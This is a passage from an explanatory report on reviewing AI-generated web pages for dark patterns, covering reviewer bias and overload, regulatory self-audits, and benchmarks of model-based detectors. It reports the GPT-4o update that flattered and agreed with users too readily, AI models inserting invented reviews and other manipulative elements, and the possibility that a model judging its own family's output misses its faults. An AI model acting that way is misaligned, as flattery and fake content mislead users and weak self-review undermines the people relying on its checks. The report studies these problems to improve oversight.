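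### Makers judging their own pages

The first person to review a generated page is usually whoever asked for it. Krauß and colleagues asked the 20 participants in the shoe-shop study what they thought of their final pages, all of which contained at least one dark pattern. Seventeen were satisfied or very satisfied, one was neutral, and two were unhappy, complaining that the design lacked modern features or that parts of it didn't work. One participant was very satisfied because they doubted that anyone could "manipulate the customers further" into signing up for the newsletter.

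The researchers then asked directly about the morality of the design. Nine participants rated it positively, five neutrally and six negatively, but only four of those six gave a moral reason. Two objected to invented reviews or ratings. A third disliked the offers that flashed around the page and made the newsletter hard to decline, and the fourth thought the page created needless urgency.

Some participants noticed a problem but approved of the page anyway. One acknowledged that the page "invents fake reviews" but still rated it positively because they thought it was legitimate for a shop to promote its own shoe. Another approved as long as the shop honoured the advertised prices and discounts.

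Knowing about dark patterns didn't obviously help. Fifteen of the 20 participants described themselves as novices or advanced beginners in deceptive design. Three called themselves proficient, and none of them was among the four who objected. The sample is far too small to show that knowledge is useless, but a team shouldn't assume that a colleague who knows the term "dark pattern" will reject a page full of them.

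Participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at work, since no real customer would see the page. On the other hand, being asked about morality prompts people to look for a moral problem, and busy employees are seldom asked. Seventeen participants also said that the person who wrote the prompts, as they had, should answer for any harm the page caused, but few of them saw any harm in their own pages.

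### Recognising a trick and noticing a gap

People who had no part in making a page don't necessarily spot its dark patterns better than those who made it. Chen and colleagues cite a study of dark patterns in mobile apps and how users perceived them (Di Geronimo and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that people often struggle to recognise dark patterns without prior knowledge. They also cite Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021) for the point that people who know about dark patterns may still fail to recognise them in practice.

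Krauß and colleagues read the 2021 study differently, as evidence that people can fall for manipulation even when they are aware of it. Its title, which begins "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it", supports that reading. A shopper may recognise a countdown as a sales trick and still hurry. That pressure matters less in review, because the reviewer isn't buying anything, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise the countdown as a trick will approve it.

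Missing information is harder to catch than a visible trick. In the Chen audit, more than 66 percent of membership sign-up components and 51 percent of account-creation components asked for personal information, such as an email address, without a privacy policy explaining how the shop would use it. Nothing on such a form looks wrong, and it may even look better than one with the policy because it has less text.

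A reviewer can see a countdown and question it, but will notice a missing privacy policy only if they remember that this kind of form needs one. Someone who has seen hundreds of forms without a policy may no longer expect one.

A written checklist of required elements for each type of screen makes omissions easier to spot, because the reviewer can look for each item in turn instead of having to remember what belongs there. The checklist for a product list would include the number of reviews behind each rating, which was missing in 24 cases in the audit, mostly from product lists. A checklist won't help with an element that nobody thought to put on it.

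### How four annotators reached agreement

Reviewers who see the same feature may disagree about whether it is a dark pattern. The four annotators in the Chen study had backgrounds in interaction design and read the Gray ontology thoroughly before starting. They labelled 30 components, compared their answers and discussed the ambiguous categories in two one-hour sessions. After a further discussion, they wrote a handbook with clearer criteria.

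The annotators then labelled two of the six rounds of components and still disagreed a great deal. They agreed easily on some patterns, but others depended on details such as the size of a component or what users could do with it. They reviewed the components that had caused the most disagreement and refined the definitions before labelling the rest. Agreement across the six rounds averaged 0.82 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha.

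That figure doesn't mean that the annotators agreed on 82 percent of the components. Alpha compares how much people disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Because a component could have several labels, Chen and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of labels that two people have in common. If one annotator labels a form "forced registration" and "missing information", and another labels it only "missing information", they share one of the two labels used, so the distance is 0.5. Identical sets of labels have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

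The observed disagreement is the average distance between the sets of labels that different annotators gave the same component. The expected disagreement is the average distance if the sets were paired at random. For example, if the expected disagreement were 0.60 and the observed disagreement were 0.108, alpha would be 1 − (0.108 ÷ 0.60), or 0.82. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.80 and above as good.

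Good agreement shows that people applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong. If a handbook told everyone to count any red button as manipulation, agreement would rise but the labels would get worse. The annotators also had similar professional backgrounds. The study's first author labelled every round, while the other three annotators took turns in pairs. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect one person's interpretation, which the others learned in discussion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some components remained controversial.

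To find out whether a label is right, a team needs evidence from outside the group, such as the shop's stock records.

### Trusting a screen that works

Reviewers also have to doubt a page that looks finished. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough "automation bias". *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this might arise in companies. It draws on hour-long interviews, held in May and June 2025, with 22 people who had built interfaces with AI tools, including designers, engineers, product managers and founders.

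Most of these people said they checked the code AI wrote, and they distrusted AI for databases, security and complex business rules, where a mistake could break a live product. They trusted it most for prototypes and simple interface work. "That's where it shines," one designer said. But dark patterns appear in the interface, so these people trusted AI most in the part of the product where they would need to look for manipulation.

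Their checks had a similar limitation. Participants tested whether a prototype followed the business rules, responded properly and adapted to different screens. One made a point of checking "whether the component behaves as expected, not just whether it looks right". Such checks help find bugs, but they would not catch a preselected newsletter box that works as designed or an invented testimonial that displays correctly.

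Li and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers accepted less than 44 percent of AI-generated code. This suggests that over-trust is far from universal, at least among experts judging code. The finding may not apply to dark patterns, because faulty code often fails when run, while a misleading sales banner produces no error.

AI tools may also reduce the number of colleagues who see a screen early. With conventional design software, designers, developers and others comment on a draft, a process that participants found slow and tiring. With AI, one person can turn an idea into a working prototype before involving anyone else. Some of the lost comments would probably have been about taste, but a colleague might also have asked where the reviews on the screen came from.

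One participant also felt "a bit ashamed" to use AI in front of sceptical senior engineers. If people hide that a model wrote a screen, the reviewer won't know to ask for the prompt or to check the facts in the copy. Other participants wanted teams to record which parts came from AI and who had signed them off.

These interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the participants all had experience with AI coding tools and many used them mainly for personal projects or early prototypes. People also tend to overstate how carefully they check, so the interviews are better evidence of what reviewers look for than of how thorough they are.

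### Faults that seldom appear

Review is also harder when most of the screens are fine. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Airport baggage screening is a familiar example, because almost every bag is harmless.

Whether this applies to interface review depends on how often the screens contain dark patterns. In the Chen audit, every deal banner contained one, so a reviewer of banners would easily stay alert. Only 5.6 percent of search panels did, or about one in 18. A reviewer could approve many search panels in a row without finding a dark pattern and begin to expect none.

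Better prompts could lead reviewers to miss a larger share of faults. If a prohibited-pattern specification removes most of the obvious faults, the remaining ones become rarer and probably subtler. After a long run of clean screens, a reviewer may conclude that the specification works and start to skim. Fewer faults might still get through overall, because there would be fewer to miss.

Interface reviewers should have some advantages over baggage screeners, since they usually have minutes instead of seconds, can click through the screen and can consult a checklist. But a dark pattern can be harder to recognize than a knife, because it may be an ordinary sentence that is untrue. The general finding is therefore a reason to expect missed faults, but a team can't use it to estimate how many.

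A team can estimate how often its reviewers miss dark patterns by planting some. Someone adds known dark patterns to copies of ordinary screens, mixes the copies into the reviewers' normal work and counts how many of the planted patterns the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20, their detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 48 to 85 percent. The result applies only to patterns like the planted ones, so the set should include missing information as well as countdowns. Afterwards, the team must make sure none of the altered copies is released.

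### More output for the same reviewers

AI also increases the number of things to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

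The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They calculated average output from the 564 developers active for at least three months. These developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, by April 2026.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain associated with AI was 1.46 times. The full increase matters more for review, because someone has to review the extra work whatever caused it. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

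| Pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show how the amount of work changed, because there were 310 pull requests in the later period for every 100 in the earlier one. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more detailed work than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. These figures are approximate because the starting dates for volume and review may not match exactly.

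A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers weren't approving AI's work carelessly. After the company set its goal, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. Still, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

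He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These findings are reassuring about ordinary code but not about dark patterns, because a cancellation page that confuses members still works as coded, and a company is unlikely to undo a change that appears to have kept more customers.

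The study covers one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and put no limit on spending on them. It also covers code in general, most of which customers never see. Other companies may have less growth in output or hire more reviewers. But wherever output grows faster than the time available for review, there is less time to review each piece of work.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much human review they do and how thorough it is, and decide in advance which changes can skip it. For interfaces, companies could reasonably decide by type of screen. A search panel might need only an automated check and an occasional human review, while a person should read every sales banner and cancellation page. Without a rule, some screens will still go unreviewed, and they may be the ones that arrive when reviewers are busiest.

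### When testers had doubts: the GPT-4o update

Even when a company has enough reviewers and gives them enough time, it can still overrule them on the basis of metrics. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later, according to FXStreet (2025).

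OpenAI said in an explanation published on 2 May that its automated evaluations had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

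Several commentators blamed OpenAI for preferring metrics to judgement. FXStreet reported that the company had ignored its testers' concerns. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' impressions.

The decision looks a little more reasonable in OpenAI's account. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its testers had not explicitly flagged it, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI also had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. The managers therefore had to weigh a vague feeling against good results from tests that did not measure sycophancy.

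Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, has some sympathy for OpenAI. It estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release. It also notes that new models often behave oddly and that it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong. If a company cancelled a launch every time a tester felt uneasy, it might rarely release a model.

A delay would have been more reasonable than cancelling or going ahead. When an experienced reviewer says something feels wrong, the team can ask for examples, name the suspected fault and test for it. In this case, the team could have sampled conversations in which users were mistaken and counted how often the model agreed with them.

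The case concerns a chatbot's behaviour, and OpenAI wrote the account itself, so it is only indirect evidence about interface review. But a team testing a sales banner could easily make the same mistake. Users may like a page that promises them a special discount, at least until they learn that everyone gets it. A high satisfaction score therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is wrong to suspect the discount is fake.

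### India's self-audits

A government can require companies to review their own interfaces, but it must then decide whether to trust the results. On 5 June 2025, India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued an advisory directing e-commerce platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months. According to *India's CCPA Mandates E-Commerce Dark Pattern Self-Audits*, an article by the law firm AMLEGALS, platforms also had to submit declarations that they were free of the 13 dark patterns defined in 2023 guidelines. Those that did not comply risked enforcement action.

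A declaration has some value even if nobody checks it. Someone at the company has to look for dark patterns, perhaps for the first time, and the company has to put its name to the answer. If a regulator later finds a preselected consent box that was there when the company made the declaration, the company can't easily claim it had never considered the question.

But the audit depends on the company's own reviewers, who can miss dark patterns for all the reasons above and whose employer wants them to find none. It is also very hard to show from a sample that a platform has no dark patterns at all. If reviewers checked a random 100 of a platform's 5,000 screens and found nothing, about 150 screens could still contain one.

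The declaration also goes out of date. If a platform generates new banners every week, a declaration that was accurate in September could be false by October. Regularly sampling new screens would be more informative than a single audit.

Someone outside the companies has to examine the platforms to learn whether the declarations are accurate. Chen and colleagues mention a similar effort elsewhere, a 2024 sweep in which 26 privacy authorities examined more than 1,000 websites and apps for deceptive design. An Indian regulator could examine a similar sample of the platforms that declared themselves free of deceptive design, and publish how many of the declarations were accurate.

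### Which changes have evidence behind them

Human review can fail for different reasons. Makers like their own pages, trained annotators disagree, overloaded reviewers approve changes without comment, and managers can overrule anyone who objects. A critic could reasonably conclude that review is mostly for show, but some of the usual remedies have more support than others.

**A handbook** has the most direct evidence. The Chen annotators went from frequent disagreement to an alpha of 0.82 while labelling the same kind of material, although the handbook's effect can't be separated from that of the discussions, the practice and the added design rationales. They still disagreed after writing the first version, so an untested handbook would probably help much less. A company should expect to try its handbook on real screens, find out where reviewers differ and revise it.

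**Training** has weaker support. Chen and colleagues report that people struggle to recognise dark patterns without prior knowledge, which suggests that teaching them about the patterns should help. But the annotators' early disagreements show that reading definitions is not enough, even for designers. In the shoe-shop study, the three people who called themselves proficient in deceptive design raised none of the moral objections. Practice on labelled examples, with discussion of mistakes, is closer than a lecture to what worked for the annotators.

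A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on how the team combines the two answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer independently catches 70 percent of faulty screens and wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless ones. If one objection is enough to block a screen, the team catches 91 percent of faulty screens but wrongly blocks 19 percent of harmless ones. If both reviewers must object, it wrongly blocks only 1 percent of harmless screens but catches just 49 percent of faulty ones.

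| Rule for sending a screen back | Faulty screens caught | Harmless screens sent back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 91% | 19% |
| Both of two reviewers object | 49% | 1% |
| At least two of three reviewers object | 78% | 3% |

Chen and colleagues counted a dark pattern only if at least two annotators agreed on it. That rule suits research, where one person's odd opinion could inflate the total. Before a release, a single objection should be enough to send a screen back for another look, because a false alarm can usually be resolved in a short conversation. A team that requires two reviewers to agree would catch fewer faults than it would with only one reviewer.

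Real reviewers aren't fully independent, so the gain will be smaller than in the table. If neither knows that a form needs a privacy policy, they won't notice when one is missing. They should at least record their answers before talking to each other. A second review also takes as much time as the first, which is difficult for a company whose reviewers already have twice as much to do. It makes sense to reserve the second review for the riskiest types of screen.

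The evidence for giving reviewers **authority to block a release** comes mainly from cases in which they lacked it. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon employees developed simpler ways to cancel Prime, but executives didn't adopt them. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, and the company launched it anyway. Designers who recognise an ethical problem find it hard to act on it without influence over the business or support from the organisation, according to Rattay and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues.

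These cases show that noticing a problem isn't enough, but they don't show that a veto would have solved it. A reviewer whose manager wants the page released today may hesitate to use a veto, and the company can give the job to someone more agreeable. A veto is more likely to work if the reviewer doesn't report to the person whose sales target depends on the page. Anyone who overrules an objection should also have to record the reason under their own name, because it is awkward to defend a fake countdown in writing by citing a 4 percent rise in conversion.

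## Benchmark tests of automated detectors

A detector can check the screens that reviewers skip when they are overloaded. It can apply fixed rules to the code, ask a language model to judge a screenshot or source file, or send an agent through a whole process and record what happens. In published tests, the model-based detectors found most of the obvious faults but missed many that were hidden or spread over several pages. One also flagged a large share of harmless screens.

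### Fixed rules on code

A fixed rule looks for one fault and gives the same answer every time. To find pre-ticked boxes, a script opens the page in a fresh browser session and records which checkboxes are selected before anyone clicks. The script should examine the running page as well as the source file, because JavaScript can tick a box after the page loads. It also needs a list of the boxes that matter, because ticking "Billing address same as delivery address" in advance saves typing, while doing the same with "Send me offers" signs people up for email they didn't request.

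To find a dialog that traps users, the script opens each dialog, looks for a button such as "Close" or "No thanks", clicks it and checks that the dialog closes. The script misses a dialog if the code doesn't label it as one. Another rule can catch some of these cases by looking for anything that covers most of the window.

For a sale countdown, the script records the time left, waits a minute and opens the page in a new session. A genuine countdown will show about a minute less. If the timer has reset to its starting value, such as 15:00, the deadline is probably fake.

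Rules like these produce evidence that a developer can reproduce, but each covers only the fault it was written for. A script that searches for "No thanks, I hate saving money" won't find a new way of shaming customers. *DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison of detection tools, including some based on machine learning, which found that together they covered only about half of the known types of dark pattern.

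A rule can do more if it can use outside facts. Kocyigit and colleagues describe a tool that compares what a cookie notice promises with the cookies the site installs. A shop could similarly compare every "Only 2 left" message with its stock figures.

### Precision, recall and F1

Benchmarks of detectors usually report three scores. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that the detector finds. F1 combines them:

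F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 42 websites hide important information. A detector flags 20 websites, and 17 of those flags are correct. Its precision is 17 ÷ 20, or 85 percent, and its recall is 17 ÷ 42, or 40.5 percent. F1, which combines the two, is 54.8 percent. This is below their simple average of 62.7 percent because F1 gives more weight to the lower score.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a false alarm may take a reviewer five minutes to check, while a missed fault reaches customers. F1 also doesn't show the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless screens that the detector flags. A team needs that figure to estimate how much work a detector will create.

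### Models that judge a screenshot

Some detectors use models trained on labelled screenshots, while others have a general-purpose language model apply written definitions. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), a study of regulatory practitioners' views on such tools, describes the output of both as indicators of possible dark patterns, so someone still has to decide whether each suspected pattern is real.

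DeceptiLens gives GPT-4o a screenshot and a question about one type of pattern, such as whether the page has harmful default settings. It also retrieves a relevant passage from the Gray ontology or from the 2021 paper by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer. GPT-4o then lists the visible features, assesses them and gives a conclusion with a quotation from the literature.

Kocyigit and colleagues compared DeceptiLens's answers with those of 14 academic experts, three of whom judged each screenshot. The published percentages correspond to 74 screenshots, and all three experts agreed on 53 of them. In that group, DeceptiLens found all 38 dark patterns but also flagged 6 of the 15 harmless screenshots.

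The detector did worse on the 21 screenshots the experts disagreed about. It found 11 of the 13 that most experts considered dark patterns, but it also flagged 7 of the 8 that most considered harmless. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.54 percent, which can't be right because accuracy was lower in both groups of screenshots (88.67 and 57.14 percent). The counts add up to 59 correct answers out of 74, or about 80 percent.

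Six false alarms on 15 screens is a rate of 40 percent, but with so few screens the true rate could be from about 20 to 64 percent. The researchers deliberately included harmless screens that resembled dark patterns, so the rate on ordinary screens may be lower.

The experts' comments help to explain the false alarms. Some said that DeceptiLens assumed a claim on the page was false. One objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful". Some explanations also didn't match the screenshot. In one case, an expert pointed out that a checkbox was not pre-ticked. A fixed rule would have read the state of the box from the code.

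Giving a model the source code as well as the screenshot would solve some of these problems. For example, the code can show that a timer resets whenever the page loads, which a screenshot can't. But testimonials would still have to be checked against the shop's records.

The experts generally rated the explanations as clear and correct, but such explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that academic citations may lead people to trust the detector without checking. As a remedy, they discuss having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the detector's answer.

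### Agents that follow a whole process

Some faults appear only when someone tries to complete a task. A cancellation link, for example, may look fine until someone clicks it and is sent back to the home page. An agent can look for such faults by using the site as a customer would.

In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California law gives people the right to see the data a broker holds about them, and the agent had to work out how to request it.

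The agent, which used GPT-5, followed the footer links on each site that looked as if they might concern privacy. It read those pages, listed every way to make a request and filled in any web form as a Californian consumer would, without submitting it. It then recorded whether each of eight dark patterns was present. Its evidence included the page address, the exact text, the action that revealed the pattern and a reason for the label, so a person could retrace its steps. Each site cost about $0.52 to check.

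The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the agent's labels for 100 of the sites with those two human annotators produced after resolving their early disagreements. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and cover only the sites where the agent completed the process.

| Dark pattern | Real cases | Found | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
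| Adding steps | 22 | 20 | 1 | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence (distracting elements) | 21 | 21 | 4 | 84.0% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Creating barriers | 49 | 42 | 4 | 91.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Feedforward ambiguity (unexpected results) | 42 | 32 | 2 | 94.1% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| Information without context | 37 | 28 | 2 | 93.3% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Conflicting information | 31 | 22 | 1 | 95.7% | 71.0% | 81.5% |
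| Privacy mazes (scattered instructions) | 22 | 16 | 10 | 61.5% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| Hidden information | 42 | 17 | 3 | 85.0% | 40.5% | 54.8% |

The agent did best on faults it could see on a single page, such as an unnecessary required field. Its F1 scores were lowest for hidden information and privacy mazes. It missed 25 of the 42 cases of hidden information, so a site without that flag may well still have the problem. With privacy mazes, the larger problem was false flags, so a reviewer should check each privacy-maze flag before asking for a redesign.

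Human reviewers also tend to miss omissions, so adding an agent to their review may not help much with them.

The agent's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. With only definitions of the eight patterns, its precision was 61 percent and its recall 60 percent. Telling it that it was an expert auditor working for a regulator raised recall to 73 percent but lowered precision to 50 percent. Adding examples of each pattern raised precision to 80 percent with almost no change in recall. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised precision to 88 percent, but this gain could be due to chance.

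These scores may be too favourable, because the researchers based many of the examples on the same 100 sites they used for the test. They removed details that identified the sites, but the agent still received descriptions of the kinds of faults it would meet. A team that writes examples from its own screens should test the detector on different screens.

### What the agent could not see or finish

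The agent's software reported that it had completed the process on 95 percent of the labelled sites. A stricter check reduced this to 87 percent, and the figure for the other 356 sites was 79 percent. The failures across all the sites had several causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network problems and timeouts | 26.7% |
| CAPTCHAs and other barriers to automated visitors | 25.8% |
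| Forms that the agent did not fully open or complete | 24.4% |
| Request pages that the agent could not find or load | 10.1% |
| Instructions in formats it could not use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| Errors in the agent's own planning or output | 5.1% |

The accuracy scores exclude sites that the agent did not complete. Overall recall was 74 percent on the labelled sites that it completed. If the excluded sites had as many dark patterns per site, the agent found only about 65 percent of the total. They may have had more, since a request page that nobody can find is itself a serious fault. Sun and colleagues counted runs where the agent couldn't find the page as failed because they couldn't tell whether the site or the agent was responsible.

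A team checking its own product before release can avoid some of these failures by turning off CAPTCHAs on a test copy and giving the agent an account. Complicated forms will probably still cause trouble. The team should record any unfinished run as "not checked", because a report with no flags could otherwise look like a pass.

Even when the agent completed the process, it often missed links that looked like ordinary text, as well as instructions inside sections it never expanded. Sun and colleagues suggest opening every expandable section and comparing the code with the screenshot after each action.

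The researchers also suspect that the agent lost track of earlier pages during long visits. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so software may shorten or drop older material. An agent that kept a list of key facts, such as every address a user can send a request to, could compare them at the end. The researchers did not test either remedy.

Some cases would remain ambiguous even if the agent's perception improved. A broker may need to verify someone's identity before releasing personal data, but demanding a passport for a simple request could be a way to discourage such requests. The agent had to answer "found" or "not found". Sun and colleagues suggest letting it mark borderline cases as uncertain, which would leave the decision to a person.

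### Noticing a pattern once or at every step

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) mainly studies whether dark patterns mislead web agents, but an appendix tests four models as detectors. At each step of a task, the model received a screenshot and the page's text and had to identify any dark pattern. An agent sees the same dark pattern several times as it moves through a site, so its score depends on whether one correct answer counts as detecting the pattern.

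| Model | Tasks with at least one correct detection | Steps with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% |

GPT-4o had the best score by task and the worst by step. The score by task seems more relevant to a check before release, since a reviewer needs only one correct flag to start looking. Even by that measure, GPT-4o missed the dark pattern in more than a quarter of tasks.

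A model can also raise its per-task score by guessing. The benchmark has six categories of dark pattern. If naming the right category were enough, a model that picked one at random at each of five steps would be right at least once in about 60 percent of tasks. Cuvin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the detectors, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o would flag a harmless page.

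None of the three benchmarks used a model released in 2026, so the scores may underestimate what current models can do. A team could test a newer model on the labelled components that Chen and colleagues published, which are closer to the team's own generated screens than data brokers' websites are. But those labels may be in the model's training data, so the team should also include some new screens of its own.

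### The same detector before and after better prompts

A detector's precision also depends on the base rate, the share of screens that contain a dark pattern. For example, a detector might find 90 percent of faulty screens and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. If 520 of a team's 1,000 screens are faulty, roughly the rate that Chen and colleagues found when the prompt stated no goal, about 91 percent of the detector's flags are correct. If the team then improves its prompts until only 50 screens in 1,000 are faulty, that share falls to about 32 percent.

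| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty screens | 520 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 468 | 45 |
| False flags | 48 | 95 |
| Faulty screens missed | 52 | 5 |
| Flags that are correct | 91% | 32% |
| Unflagged screens that are faulty | 11% | 0.6% |

Before the change, nearly every flag is correct. The team should fix its prompts first, because reviewing 516 flagged screens would take a long time and still miss 52 faulty screens that the detector did not flag.

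Afterwards, about two flags in three are wrong, although the detector is no worse. It is still useful for deciding which screens people should check. At five minutes a screen, checking the 140 flagged screens takes about 12 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. But the team should not automatically block every flagged screen or send it to a model for repair, because most of them have nothing wrong with them and a repair can damage a harmless page.

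Counting flags also gives a poor measure of progress. The number of flags falls by 73 percent, while the number of faulty screens falls by 90 percent. A team that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

share of faulty screens = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

After the change, the detector flags 14 percent of screens, so the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent. The estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are, and these can change. If better prompts remove the obvious faults and leave subtle ones, recall will probably fall below 90 percent.

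When faults are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than finding the last few faults does. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, the detector would produce 19 false flags instead of 95, and 70 percent of its flags would be correct. If recall rose from 90 to 100 percent instead, 34 percent of its flags would be correct. With the 40 percent false-alarm rate from the DeceptiLens test, the detector would wrongly flag 380 of the 950 harmless screens.

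False alarms also add up when a detector checks for many patterns. The data-broker agent checked for eight patterns and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the cases in which a pattern was absent. If those errors were independent, a site with none of the patterns would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag. A team should therefore measure false alarms per screen, with all its checks switched on.

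### Models judging their own family's output

The easiest way to set up a detector is to ask the model that wrote a screen to check it. But a model that adds invented testimonials to a page may also fail to flag them in review. Another model from the same developer may have the same problem, since the two may share training data and methods.

The DECEPTICON results hint that a model may be worse at detecting dark patterns it created itself. Cuvin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to create the dark patterns in the benchmark's 600 generated tasks, which make up most of the benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the lowest detection rate per task. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, did better than GPT-4o when detection was measured per step. The differences per task were also small, and people had removed almost 70 percent of the tasks originally generated before the test. Another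 possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weaker detector in general.

To find out, a team needs to collect screens from at least two model families and have each model judge every set. Suppose two models have the following recall on faulty screens.

| Judge (invented figures) | Screens by model A | Screens by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% |

Model A does 20 points worse on screens it generated. Model B also does 5 points worse on those screens, so they seem to be somewhat harder to judge. The other 15 points could come from model A missing faults in its own output. With only 100 faulty screens in each set, a difference of that size could still be chance, so the test would need several hundred. It should also include harmless screens, in case a model is less likely to flag any screen produced by its own family.

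The three benchmarks don't establish whether a model can fairly judge its own family's output, so a team shouldn't rely on self-review alone. Using a judge from another developer is a simple precaution, though that model may have been trained on many of the same websites. The judge should receive the screen and the relevant business records before the first model's rationale, because a persuasive explanation could influence its answer. A person should also check a random sample of the screens that the judge passed, because those screens will include any faults that both models missed.

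## Tests on users: measuring what a design does

An effect test measures how a screen affects people, which reviewers and detectors can only predict. Many companies already do part of this when they compare sales from two versions of a page, but sales figures don't show what customers thought they were buying.

### Two pages with the same sales

Suppose a shop offers a membership with a free first month and a monthly fee afterwards. A model writes two new sign-up pages, and each raises the share of visitors who join from 10 to 15 percent. Page A explains the savings on delivery more clearly. Page B puts the fee in small grey type and hides the link to decline.

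| Result (invented figures) | Neutral page | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who joined | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| New members who knew about the fee | 92% | 93% | 58% |
| New members who cancelled soon after the first charge | 12% | 11% | 41% |
| Typical time to decline | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 19 seconds |

The first row can't separate the two pages, but each of the others can.

To measure understanding, the shop should ask people what they agreed to right after they decide, when they can no longer see the page. "What will happen next month?" is a better question than "Did you know there is a fee?", which gives away the answer. People can misunderstand even a simple click. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, gave volunteers a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners on the sites they visited. Clicking the "x" closed the banner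 without changing the cookie settings, but 60 percent of users believed it rejected all cookies.

Later cancellations are informative only if members know they joined and can leave easily. A quicker alternative is to remind people of their choice, explain it plainly and offer to reverse it immediately.

A team doesn't need to recruit users to count the steps it takes to accept or refuse. The time users take is harder to interpret because careful readers are also slow, so the team should compare it with the time they take on a neutral page. Extra steps can matter more than appearance. When Farronato and colleagues moved "reject all" behind another click, the probability of rejecting cookies fell by 17.1 percent on sites they had asked people to visit and by 9.4 percent in ordinary browsing. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2 to 3.3 percent, and greying out the other options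 raised it by less than 2 percent. These figures come from a preliminary draft.

The neutral page shows how many people would have accepted anyway. In the cookie experiment, 55 percent accepted everything in ordinary browsing even when the banner had no dark pattern, so a high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) describes two other problems with user tests: people click "accept" out of habit, and participants in a controlled experiment may expect the researchers to protect their data. It proposes calculating how strongly each button draws the eye instead, which avoids both problems but can't show whether anyone misunderstood the banner.

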